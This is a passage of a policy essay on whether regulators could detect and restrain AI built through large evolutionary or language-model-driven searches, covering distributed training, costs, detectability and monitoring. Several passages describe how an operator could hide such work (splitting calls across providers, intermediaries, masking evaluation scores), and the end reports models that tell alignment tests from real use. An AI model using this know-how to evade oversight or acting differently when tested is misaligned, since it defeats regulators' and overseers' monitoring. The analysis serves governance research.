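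Sarkar and colleagues used this method to train a 14-billion-weight model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13 to 30 per cent. They could not train that model with GRPO on the same hardware because GRPO's gradient calculations needed too much memory. Kaya and Hashemi later improved the method by testing each random change in one direction instead of both. In the same training time, this raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics problems by a further 7.9 percentage points.

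All these models had already learned from large amounts of text through ordinary gradient training. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model's best score was 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A Transformer with the same number and width of layers, which they trained with gradients, scored 3.58. But the run with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the gradient run, and runs with small populations scored much worse.

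The factor of 180 is a rough guide, because the two networks had different designs and the gradient run might have caught up if it had used more data. If the same ratio held at larger scales, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train with gradients would take nearly 2 × 10^26 with evolution strategies. An operator who chose evolution strategies to save on communication would then need far more chips, which would make the search harder to hide. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often take many GPU-hours even for models already trained, and become slow when few chips are available to run the tests in parallel.

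### Large candidates need large sites

Each site has to hold and run a whole candidate, however little data the sites send each other. The 32-billion-weight model that Hayes and colleagues trained takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which just fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, more than 12 times the memory of an H100. A site that trains its candidate with gradients needs several times more memory than one that only runs it, because it must also store the gradients and a record of recent changes.

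Training time also limits how small each site can be. If one H100 can train a 10^21 FLOP candidate in a month, training a 10^24 FLOP candidate in the same time would take about 1,000 H100s, drawing roughly 1.4 megawatts. A 10^25 FLOP candidate would take about 10,000 H100s and 14 megawatts. A site that large is roughly within the range that satellites can detect.

The size of the smallest useful site depends on how much training a candidate needs before the outer loop can judge it. Nobody knows whether small candidates are a good guide to large ones in a search for general intelligence. If they are, as in architecture search, the sites can be small, and only the final candidate needs a large one. If general intelligence appears only in large, fully trained candidates, the search has to use large sites from the start.

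### Gradient training over slow links

Low-communication training relaxes some of these limits by letting several sites train one candidate together. Its best-known form is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same model and trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, update their copies and repeat.

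Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often let sites synchronise up to 500 times less frequently. In the earlier example, the home connection needed 27 minutes to send the changes after every five seconds of computing. If the sites exchanged them only every 500 steps, they would compute for about 42 minutes between exchanges, so the chips would be busy about 60 per cent of the time instead of less than 1 per cent. Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the waiting further by sending parts of the model in turn while training continues.

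However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good models may be worse than any of them. Each site must still hold a full copy of the model, or share one with its neighbours over a faster link. Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether similar savings are possible when developers split a single copy between sites.

The table compares what one site would have to send for a model with 10 billion weights.

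| Method | Data to send | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | 20 gigabytes | every step |
| Low-communication gradient training | 20 gigabytes, or less with compression | as rarely as every 500 steps |
| Population search that passes on weights | 20 gigabytes per survivor | once a generation |
| Evolution strategies | a seed and a score for each test | every step |

By mid-2025, the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained models of around 10 billion weights on GPUs on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. According to Kryś and colleagues, these models did worse on standard tests than others of similar size, but the companies were mainly trying to show that such training was possible. Prime Intellect also used reinforcement learning across many sites to produce INTELLECT-2, which seemed to do worse than the model it started from.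 It is unclear whether the distance between sites was the cause, since reinforcement learning can also fail at a single site.

By May 2026, Lidin and colleagues had used a compressed version of the method to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. That was a sevenfold increase in model size within about a year, though Covenant-72B is still far smaller than the largest open models. The chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, and compressing the data to less than a hundredth of its size caused a negligible loss of quality.

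Large companies also train models across several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across data centres they owned or controlled. Kryś and colleagues expect this to become more common because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. These sites are large, so spreading a run over several of them does little to conceal it.

### How regulators could respond

Kryś and colleagues warn that these methods could let more groups train capable models, make the training harder for authorities to detect, and allow an operator to divide a run between providers so that none sees its full size. They warn that runs could also become difficult to stop. If volunteers' computers coordinate directly with one another, training can continue when some of them drop out, and no single company or person is in charge. No project had become fully decentralised in this way by mid-2025,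 but some aimed to.

The most sceptical view Ansari reports is that of the researcher Mueller, who considers AI computing to be just distributed computing. On this view, regulating it as a general capability would require total control over the world's networked computers, which Mueller calls unrealistic at best. The argument is stronger for small candidates, which could run on almost any recent graphics card, than for large ones, which need many specialised chips.

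*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models distributed training as more expensive than centralised training but feasible above some regulatory thresholds. It recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

Barnett discusses several responses to distributed training, some of which would work better than others against a search. One is to require monitoring of any cluster with more than a set amount of memory. Because each site has to hold a whole candidate, this would limit the size of the candidates that unmonitored sites could handle, but it would not stop a search whose candidates were small.

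Governments could also require monitoring of smaller clusters. This would cover more of the sites a search might use, but Barnett warns that it would make tracking harder and more intrusive. As the size threshold fell, the rule would apply to universities, small firms and eventually people with powerful home computers. Another option is to ask internet providers to look for the data transfers that distributed training produces. This would work better for detecting gradient training, which regularly exchanges many gigabytes, than for detecting a population search.

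Tracking chips applies both to searches at a single site and to searches spread over many, since spreading a search out does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Barnett recommends that governments find existing stockpiles, require that new chips work only if they securely report their location, and steer small customers towards renting computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. New chips are much easier to track than those already sold, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly.

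Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication methods change where developers can do the computing without reducing how much they need. They also think large companies will keep their lead, since those companies can adopt any improvement in distributed training too.

Barnett would go further and restrict research that makes distributed training more effective, as part of an international agreement to restrain AI. Google and smaller groups still publish such research openly. The restrictions would also have to cover much of the work on evolution strategies, although many researchers in that field want to save memory or improve a model's reasoning and have no particular interest in training across distant sites.

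## What is left to see when a search starts from pretrained models?

A search can reuse a pretrained model, which somebody has already trained, usually at great expense. This can reduce the computation needed for every part of the search. If the model proposes candidates, the search may need fewer of them. If it judges candidates, it can replace a test that would be slow or that nobody knows how to write. If the operator builds candidates out of pretrained models, the candidates need little or no further training.

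### Proposing candidates

The AutoML-Zero search changed programs at random, but a language model can make the changes instead. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that does this for mathematical problems. The user supplies a program that scores answers and a skeleton program with one function left to write. FunSearch shows a language model two earlier versions of that function, in order of score, and the model writes another. Ordinary processors then run the new program and score it. If it works, it joins the population and may appear in a later prompt. The language model's weights never change.

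In one test, FunSearch looked for a program that builds a certain collection of vectors, which mathematicians use to study how many points one can choose without any three lying in a line. The largest possible collection had 3,003 members. FunSearch built it in two of five runs and needed about two million programs. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes a comparison in which the researchers replaced the language model with random mutations, such as inserting a multiplication or swapping one variable for another. Although they had tuned these mutations to the problem, every run was still at least 240 members short after more than 50 million programs and had stopped improving.

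Most random changes to a program break it or make it worse. A language model has learned from large amounts of human code, so it tends to write programs that run and that reuse patterns people have found useful. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model makes much use of information about the problem, and regard it as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. Even such a source can greatly reduce the number of trials a search needs. If one proposal in 100,000 improves on the best program so far, 20 successive improvements take about two million trials on average, compared with about 2,000 if one proposal in 100 does.

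Later systems have needed far fewer trials. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, rewrites whole files of code instead of one short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of samples from the system's language models are enough, compared with millions for FunSearch. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a search that tested fewer than 150 programs to find a better way than AlphaEvolve's to pack 26 circles into a square. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a top-ranked result on its benchmark after 2,100 calls to language models and contrasts this with FunSearch's two million programs.

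These comparisons exaggerate the progress, because the problems differ and each model call now uses more computation. FunSearch used small, fast models and gained nothing from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models and gives them much longer prompts. The computation per search has therefore probably fallen by less than the number of trials has.

An operator can also use the saved compute for more thorough tests. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to test each new candidate. Testing 2,000 candidates would then take 200,000 compute-hours. If the tests ran on H100s, 83 chips could finish them in 100 days, drawing about 0.12 megawatts. That is roughly an eightieth of the power at which a site becomes detectable by satellite.

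### Judging candidates

Some searches have no obvious score to aim for. Researchers in artificial life, for example, look for simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns, but they have no reliable formula for "lifelike" or "interesting". In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a pretrained model called CLIP to score the simulations. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, which are similar when a picture and a caption match.

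The search finds a simulation that fits a written description by running each candidate and scoring how well pictures of it match the text. To find one that keeps changing, it compares each picture with the most similar earlier picture from the same simulation, and scores the simulation higher when even the closest match looks different. The search found grid-based worlds that, like Conway's Game of Life, keep producing new patterns.

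A judge of this kind could help with the training environments, which Clune considered the hardest part of an AI-GA. POET could accept or reject an obstacle course by checking how well its robots did there. A much wider search would need to tell a worthwhile new environment from a pointless one without asking a person each time. CLIP only partly meets this need, because it judges how a simulation looks, and a world can look new without teaching a learner anything. The computer also still has to run every simulation before CLIP can judge it.

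Language models can judge programs too. AlphaEvolve's users can have a model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as how simple a program is. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) includes searches in which Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, both wrote and judged the programs. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 16 gigabytes, so it fits on one good consumer graphics card.

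### Merging existing models

The third approach uses the pretrained models themselves as the material for the search. Developers often take an open model and train it further for a particular purpose, such as mathematics or Japanese. If two models share the same ancestor, anyone can combine what they learned by adding their changes to the ancestor's weights:

new weights = base weights + a × (Japanese model − base) + b × (maths model − base)

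Suppose one weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.20 in the Japanese model and 0.90 in the maths model. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the merged weight is 1.00 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 1.02. The calculation is trivial, but people used to rely on intuition to find settings that produce a good model.

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) used evolution to find the settings. The team, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wanted a model that could solve mathematical problems in Japanese. They started from one Japanese model and two maths models, each with 7 billion weights and all descended from the same base. The search adjusted how strongly each model counted and how many of its changes from the base to keep. It tried 1,000 merges and scored each on 1,069 questions, without any gradient training.

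On a separate set of 250 questions, the three original models answered 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent correctly, and the best merge answered 52.0 per cent. Ordinary further training on the same 1,069 questions reached at most 43.2 per cent. The researchers also evolved the order in which data passed through the layers of two models, using 100 generations of 128 candidates. Combining both methods raised the score to 55.2 per cent.

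The first search needed little computation, by a rough estimate. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word. If each question and answer came to 500 tokens, testing one merge took about 7.5 × 10^15 operations, and testing all 1,000 took about 7.5 × 10^18. An H100 could do that in five hours at the usual rate, or in about 21 hours at 10 per cent of its top speed. The Japanese model was a refinement of an earlier one, whose developers had trained it on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. At about six operations per weight per token, that training alone took about 4 × 10^21 operations, more than 500 times as many as the search.

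The policy writer Dean Ball cited this work in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* to argue against compute thresholds. He noted that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, already held thousands of open models that anyone could merge, but conceded that nobody yet knew how well the method generalised. Akiba and colleagues report that others have since used the method to combine image generators, and that two widely used software packages now include it.

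Ball is right that merging can add capability with almost no computation, but this result is little evidence of how far merging can go. One of the maths models already scored 83.2 per cent on similar problems in English, and the Japanese model could already read the questions. The search combined these two abilities in one model. Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that the merged model inherited the limitations of its sources. It sometimes gave illogical answers. There is no evidence yet that merging can produce abilities well beyond those of the source models.

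### What published searches cost

The cheapest well-documented example comes from geography. Lou, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms*, used language models to improve an algorithm that divides a map into regions where different statistical relationships hold. Each search made 100 rounds of changes on a single computer with an Apple M5 chip, while the language models ran on their providers' computers. A search took 10 to 52 minutes and used about 2 to 4 million tokens, which cost $6 to $11 at list prices.

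Lou and colleagues measured the time needed to discover an algorithm separately from the time needed to run it. The search selected programs for accuracy without regard to speed, so some were slow. Algorithms from the most elaborate version of the search took an average of 70 seconds per map, compared with 0.67 seconds for the original. At that rate, running one on all 150 test maps takes almost three hours, while finding it took 32 minutes. One evolved program needed more than ten minutes on each of 19 maps because it had no rule for stopping early.

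The extra running time explained only part of the improvement. The original algorithm's agreement with the true regions rose from 0.801 to 0.854 (1 is perfect) when the researchers gave it slightly more time than the evolved algorithm. The evolved algorithm reached 0.894. A regulator would have had very little evidence of either the search or its result.

Searches for better AI models take more computing, because the candidates still have to be trained. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes searches at Meta in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the code of several kinds of model. A complete run consisted of five searches with 100 proposals each, followed by tests of the best designs on more data or at a larger scale. It took tens of GPU-hours for models that predict how long people will watch a video, hundreds for ranking models and reinforcement-learning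 algorithms, and thousands for language models. Policy restrictions kept Peng and colleagues from publishing exact figures.

Their other details are enough to estimate the compute used to train the language models. Each model had about 185 million weights, and a full training run used 97 billion tokens and about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. One version of the search trained every candidate in full and completed 70 runs, or about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP. At the rate used for H100s, that is about 5,300 GPU-hours. With eight chips each, the five searches would finish in five or six days and draw about 56 kilowatts in total. These figures exclude the compute GPT-5.5 used to write the proposals.

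None of those 70 candidates raised the model's accuracy by the required 1 per cent. With the same total GPU time, a second version tried its ideas on 2 or 5 per cent of the text, tested promising ones on about 10 per cent, and fully trained only those that passed both stages. Of the 39 candidates trained in full, 13 succeeded. The second version got better results from fewer full training runs, and the researchers used the GPU time this saved to run more small trials.

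| Search | Year | What it searched for | Candidates or proposals | Cost of one run, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, by Romera-Paredes and colleagues | 2023 | Programs that build mathematical objects | About 2 million | $800–1,400 |
| Model merging, by Akiba and colleagues | 2024 | A model for mathematics in Japanese | 1,000 | About 5–21 GPU-hours (estimate) |
| AlphaEvolve, by Novikov and colleagues | 2025 | Algorithms and mathematical constructions | Thousands | – |
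| *ShinkaEvolve* | 2025 | A way to pack 26 circles | Under 150 | – |
| *The Little Scientist* | 2026 | A solution to a benchmark problem | 2,100 model calls | – |
| Peng and colleagues, watch time | 2026 | A better prediction method | 500 | Tens of GPU-hours |
| Peng and colleagues, language models | 2026 | Better architecture and training code | 500 | Thousands of GPU-hours |
| Lou and colleagues | 2026 | A better map-dividing algorithm | 100 | $6–11 |

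The cost of one run can understate the cost of a result when most runs fail. FunSearch found a record-size set of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, but only 4 of 140 runs found it. If each run had cost as much as the one in the table, all 140 would have cost between $112,000 and $196,000.

### Most of the computation came earlier

Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model, and someone else then uses that model in a search that takes another 10^21, or 0.01 per cent of the total. Training the model over 100 days would draw 4 megawatts and cost at least $10 million in rent, while the search would occupy one H100 for a month and cost between $1,000 and $2,100. It would take 10,000 such searches to match the computation used in training.

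FunSearch's supplement estimates that repeating its two-million-program search with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion weights, would take two days on 15 A100 chips and five ordinary servers. The chips could do at most about 8 × 10^20 operations in that time. The search would use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours, about 0.5 per cent of the energy used to train StarCoder. Its average power would be 5 to 10 kilowatts, at most a thousandth of the smallest load a satellite analyst could hope to detect.

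The share was larger than 0.01 per cent partly because StarCoder was a small model, and repeated attempts can raise it much further. If each of the 140 attempts at the eight-dimensional problem had used as much energy as this run, the total would have been about 70 per cent of the energy used to train StarCoder. A single search needs little computation when it reuses a model, but a long research programme can still use a lot.

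A search for general AI might also need much larger candidates than these. In the earlier example, a million candidates took 10^27 FLOP in total. If a language model's proposals were good enough to cut that to 1,000 candidates, the total would fall to 10^24 FLOP. But if each of those 1,000 candidates took 10^24 FLOP to train, the total would be back at 10^27. Better proposals don't reduce the compute needed to train each candidate, though reusing trained weights could.

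Nobody has shown that language models can reduce the number of candidates a thousandfold in a search for general AI. The largest reductions so far come from problems where a computer can score each answer quickly and precisely.

### What these searches have produced

People who argue that search is easy to regulate can reply that the low-compute searches have improved components and tools, but have not produced general AI from nothing. This is true of every search in the table. Romera-Paredes and colleagues state that FunSearch works best when a problem has an efficient scoring program, scores that reward small improvements, and a skeleton with one part left to fill in. AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need manual experiments. General intelligence has no comparable scoring program, and Clune doubted that a search could select for it directly from the start.

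The gains in AI models have also been modest. The best design that Peng and colleagues found raised their small language model's average accuracy by about one percentage point, to 41.25 per cent. Their best new reinforcement-learning algorithm did well on the problems used during the search, but it solved 23.10 per cent of a fresh set of programming problems, slightly less than the unmodified algorithm's 23.26 per cent.

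However, an operator with a capable pretrained model does not need to produce general AI from scratch. The search only has to supply what the model lacks, and nobody knows how much that is. The components in question are also the ones an AI-GA is supposed to learn. Peng and colleagues searched for architectures and learning algorithms, two of Clune's three parts, and Kumar and colleagues searched for simulated worlds, which are related to the third. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that Clune helped develop, searches for better coding agents by letting them rewrite their own code, while the language model inside them stays the same.

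Improved components can also reduce the computing that the next search needs. AlphaEvolve found a way to speed up the training of the language models it runs on. A regulator therefore cannot treat tools and AI systems as entirely separate, although a few such improvements would not amount to general AI.

Another reply is that the pretrained model itself came from a large and visible computation. A government can regulate the companies that train the strongest models, because they are few and well known. Their training is visible more through publicity than by satellite, since a 4-megawatt training run is below the rough limit for detection from above, but a company has to announce a model to sell it.

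Knowing who trained a model does not reveal who later searches with it, though. The training may have finished years before the search began, in another country, and for an ordinary commercial purpose. One model can support any number of searches, so counting large training runs does not show how many searches are under way. Training itself also becomes less visible as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

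The government would therefore have to use its influence over the developer, for example by asking it to watch for searches or to keep the model's weights private. The effect of either measure depends on how people access the model.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers receives every prompt its customers send. In a search like FunSearch, thousands of prompts follow the same pattern: each contains earlier programs in order of score and a request for a better one. The company could probably find this pattern if it looked. It would then know what the customer was trying to improve, which is much more than it could learn from electricity use.

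Some providers offer the search itself as a service. Google Cloud lets customers use AlphaEvolve through an account with billing enabled. Its introductory exercise takes less than an hour and requires no knowledge of evolutionary methods. The customer's own computer tests the candidates, without a GPU. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the service tracks each experiment and every change to a program. Google therefore has a record of who is running a search and how it is progressing, even though the tests happen elsewhere.

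Providers of general-purpose models would find it harder to spot a search, because programmers ask these models to improve code all day and a search with 100 or 2,000 calls would be a tiny part of that traffic. As proposals get better and searches need fewer calls, they become even harder to spot. An operator could also divide the calls among several providers, or go through an intermediary. Lou and colleagues reached OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies, so OpenAI may not know which customer sent a given prompt. Providers would also have to read private code to look for searches, and many legitimate customers would object.

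Monitoring the chips would not help much either. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that in an AlphaEvolve-style search the discovery happens entirely at inference time, with a language model that nobody trains on the problem. A classifier that looks for training would have none to detect, unless the candidates were themselves neural networks.

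When an operator downloads a model's weights, no model provider sees the prompts. The operator can run the model on its own chips or on chips rented from a cloud company, which would not normally look at the prompts either. Open-source search programs in the style of AlphaEvolve, such as OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, are also available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports competitive results on one set of problems with a single open-weight model and default settings.

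Open models can produce worse results. In the FunSearch experiments, StarCoder never built the full collection of 3,003 vectors in five runs, while Google's model, Codey, did so twice. StarCoder's results still improved on the best published bound for the underlying problem. AlphaEvolve also does better with stronger language models, so an operator who wanted the best proposals might have to accept a provider's oversight.

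The largest open models need at least 13 H100s to run, which together draw about 18 kilowatts, still very little by a regulator's standards. Copies of released weights can spread to any number of computers, and the developer has no practical way to recall them. A government that wanted providers to watch for searches that use a particular model would have to arrange this before the developer released the weights.

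## Would a costly search give authorities time to act?

A search for general AI from scratch might need a huge amount of computation and still finish quickly. That possibility weakens the reassuring argument that a costly search would also take a long time, so authorities could find it and step in before it succeeded. Some searches that reuse pretrained models finish in under an hour, but they need little computation.

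### Generations run one after another

Candidates in the same generation can run side by side, because none of them needs another's score. The next generation has to wait, because the outer loop cannot choose parents until it knows how the current candidates did. This sets a minimum time for the search:

minimum time = number of generations × time for one generation

A search with 1,000 generations takes 2.7 years if each one lasts a day, and about a week if each lasts ten minutes. Extra chips let the operator test more candidates at once, but they shorten a 1,000-generation search only if they shorten the generations.

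| Length of one generation | 100 generations | 1,000 generations | 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17 hours | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| 1 day | 100 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| 30 days | 8 years | 82 years | 820 years |

Population size is not in the formula, although it greatly affects how much computation the search uses. With ten-minute generations, a search that takes a week testing 1,000 candidates at a time would also take a week testing a million at a time, but would use 1,000 times as much computation. Rounds can be very short when the candidates are small. POET, for example, completed 25,200 rounds in about ten days, or one every 34 seconds.

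A generation lasts as long as its slowest candidate takes to test. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) capped the length of every trial so that processors did not sit idle while a few long trials finished. The AutoML-Zero search had no fixed generations, since it replaced one program at a time, but a program still had to be tested before it could have offspring. The longest line of descent therefore set a minimum time for the search.

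An operator can also put more chips on each candidate. In the earlier example of 1,000 generations of 1,000 candidates at 10^21 FLOP each, one H100 needs about a month per candidate. With one chip per candidate, the search would use only 1,000 chips but take about 80 years. With 100 chips per candidate, a generation would take seven hours and the whole search nine or ten months. With 1,000 chips per candidate, or a million in all, the search would take a month. Adding chips eventually stops helping, because a learner must take its training steps in order and the chips must exchange results at each step.

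Salimans and colleagues showed how much faster a small search can run on more processors. They taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in ten minutes on 1,440. With 80 times as many cores, training was about 66 times as fast, so total computation rose by only about a fifth. On Atari video games, their one-hour runs used about as much computation as another group's one-day runs with a gradient-based method, and did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

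There is a mathematical limit to this kind of speed-up. Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, studied searches that make each new candidate by randomly changing one earlier candidate. Suppose a candidate consists of n yes-or-no choices and the search tests p candidates in each round. They proved that, except with a vanishingly small probability, finding a particular target takes at least this many tests:

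tests ≥ the larger of p × n / (60 × ln p) and roughly n × ln n

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by p gives the minimum number of rounds. For a candidate with a million choices, the minimum is about 14,000 rounds with 1,000 candidates per round, 1,200 rounds with a million, and 800 rounds with a billion. Going from a million to a billion candidates per round lowers the minimum number of rounds by only a third but raises the minimum number of tests more than 600-fold.

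This partly supports the reassuring argument, since an operator in a hurry may have to run a much larger and more visible search. But 800 rounds of ten minutes each take less than six days. The proof also does not cover searches that combine two parents, follow gradients or use a language model to generate proposals, and any of these might need fewer rounds.

### The same computation can suddenly be enough

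Even in a slow search, authorities would need to know when success was close. Clune gives a reason to doubt that they could judge this from the amount of computation. He describes a case in which researchers combine the right components and an open-ended process begins to progress rapidly, although the same amount of computation had achieved little before.

Suppose a method needs 10^28 FLOP to succeed, but a laboratory gives each attempt only 10^25, so every attempt fails. Then someone adds a component that cuts the requirement by a factor of 1,000, and the next attempt succeeds with the same chips, electricity and running time as the failures. A regulator with a perfect meter on every chip could not tell the successful attempt from the failed ones. Reductions of this size do happen, at least on narrow problems. Weight sharing, for example, cut the computation for architecture search about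 20,000-fold.

Testing the components separately might not reveal the change in advance. Clune, discussing the manual path, points out that a component can work well with some components and badly with others. An improvement that helps only in large runs would also look useless in a small experiment, and Davidson notes that some improvements even reduce performance at small scale.

The researcher might learn of the success only afterwards. Clune writes that the science-fiction story of a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find sentient life is far more conceivable with an AI-GA than on the manual path. If the researcher gives the AI-GA a definite target, such as passing the Turing test (convincing people in conversation that it is human), the search would stop when it got there, whereas an open-ended search would continue.

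In 2019, however, he thought a sudden success was unlikely any time soon, and he expected signs of much progress beforehand. But he also thought it possible that, just before such a success, nobody would believe an AI-GA was in sight.

If gw is right that OpenAI applied two years of research at once to its language models in early 2026, that loosely resembles Clune's picture of components coming together. It is weak evidence for his warning, though, because OpenAI probably used more computation too, and its earlier models were already very capable.

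The episode is better evidence of how late outsiders can learn of a step. Cotra and Denain date the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the figures until November. A search of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s could have run from start to finish in about that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by models that reason before they answer. Epoch fitted several curves to past results and checked which one best predicted results left out of the fit. This method can confirm a step only after enough later models have appeared.

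Limiting computation could make the eventual advance larger. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a cap on how well language models may predict text. Companies would keep discovering improvements they were not allowed to use, and anyone who stole these improvements or broke the cap could then advance very quickly. The same could happen if a government limited the size of searches while research on their components continued. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap, because the delay is valuable in itself and the companies might lift the cap gradually.

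Reading the code at the start would not reliably show where the search was heading either. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the starting conditions of an open-ended search are often so far removed from its eventual products that predicting the effect of even a small change may be intractable. The designer chooses what the search rewards, but this only indirectly determines what it produces. Natural selection, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, which seem unrelated to intelligence, and still produced human minds. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, or to an organisation that allocates research funds.

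They also think such searches may have regularities that people could learn to exploit. One experiment they propose is to run a search for a fixed time, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies reached similar results, past runs might help forecast future ones. If the results diverged widely, the same amount of computation would have led to very different products, and a regulator could infer even less from a FLOP count. Evidence from biology is mixed on whether evolution would repeat itself.

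### Finding is expensive and using is cheap

The amount of computing a search requires stops protecting anyone once the search succeeds, because people can use the result without repeating the search. The table compares the earlier search of 10^27 FLOP with its result, assuming that the winner has 3 billion weights.

| Task | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Running the whole search | 100,000 H100s for nine to ten months |
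| Retraining the winner from a description of its design | One H100 for about a month |
| Copying the trained winner over a 100-megabit home connection | About eight minutes |
| Running the winner | One H100 |

Retraining the winner takes a millionth of the computation used to find it. A general AI might well be much larger, but the gap would still be wide. Even a terabyte of weights, as in the largest open models, would take only 22 hours to send over the home connection and 20 seconds over a fast data-centre link. Barnett's GPU figures for ordinary frontier models show the same contrast between training and running.

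The operator also keeps the chips that ran the search. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could switch from testing candidates to running more than 7,000 copies of a model that needs 13 chips per copy. Barnett is especially worried about models that can do AI research, because they could quickly find better algorithms just by running. The next search might then need far less computation than the first.

He mentions two things that could narrow the gap. First, the sharp difference between training and running a model comes from how AI is currently built, and it may become less clear. Second, some models become more capable when they run for longer on each problem. If a model were dangerous only when run this way with a great deal of computation, people might be able to misuse it only on large clusters that authorities already monitored, so visibility would still help after the discovery.

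A search that needs a lot of computing may give authorities time to act mainly before it produces a dangerous model, and mistakes would be hard to undo. Barnett rates 15 developments that could make governments lose their ability to restrain AI, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two of those five are developing and releasing a "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. He rates tampering with the monitoring of chips as reversible. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but he gives specific reasons for them.

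Deleting a model does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. During ordinary training, developers keep copies of the weights on many chips and save many intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof records, someone might have recovered the weights by measuring the chips' physical behaviour, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. A population search could leave even more places to check, since every site that trained or received a winning candidate might still have it. If the winning design is a short program, researchers who have read it may be able to reproduce it from memory.

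According to Barnett, if a model stays with its developer, governments could monitor what the developer runs and watch for attempts to remove the weights, although a copy might have got out before monitoring began. If the developer had shared the weights with a small group, authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, authorities effectively cannot prevent its use.

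### Warnings from inside the project

The best reply to Clune's warning is that a long search produces results along the way. The outer loop has to score candidates to choose among them, and those scores measure progress as the search runs. An inspector who could give the surviving candidates new tests would learn far more than one who counted operations. In a search like POET, the inspector could see how hard the courses had become and which ones the robots could solve. If general intelligence emerged gradually, such tests might give warning long before the search ended. Barnett suggests resident inspectors, modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as one way for governments to follow progress inside AI companies.

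Language-model developers already rely on intermediate measurements. Kaplan says that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. Mowshowitz quotes a comment that loss is a much better basis for such limits than computation alone, because efficiency gains seem to drive much of the progress.

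But any single measure can miss a new component, as loss missed reinforcement learning in the comparison of GPT-4o and o3. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. An AI-GA would be even harder to track with one number, because its candidates might differ in architecture, learning rule and environment.

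An operator who wanted to hide progress could also make the results look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a language model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have an infinitely bad score for predicting ordinary text. That trick would be obvious, but they expect subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

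Testing is getting harder even when the developer is honest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) examined 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like bait. Early candidates in a search from scratch could not do this, but later ones, for which accurate tests would matter most, might.

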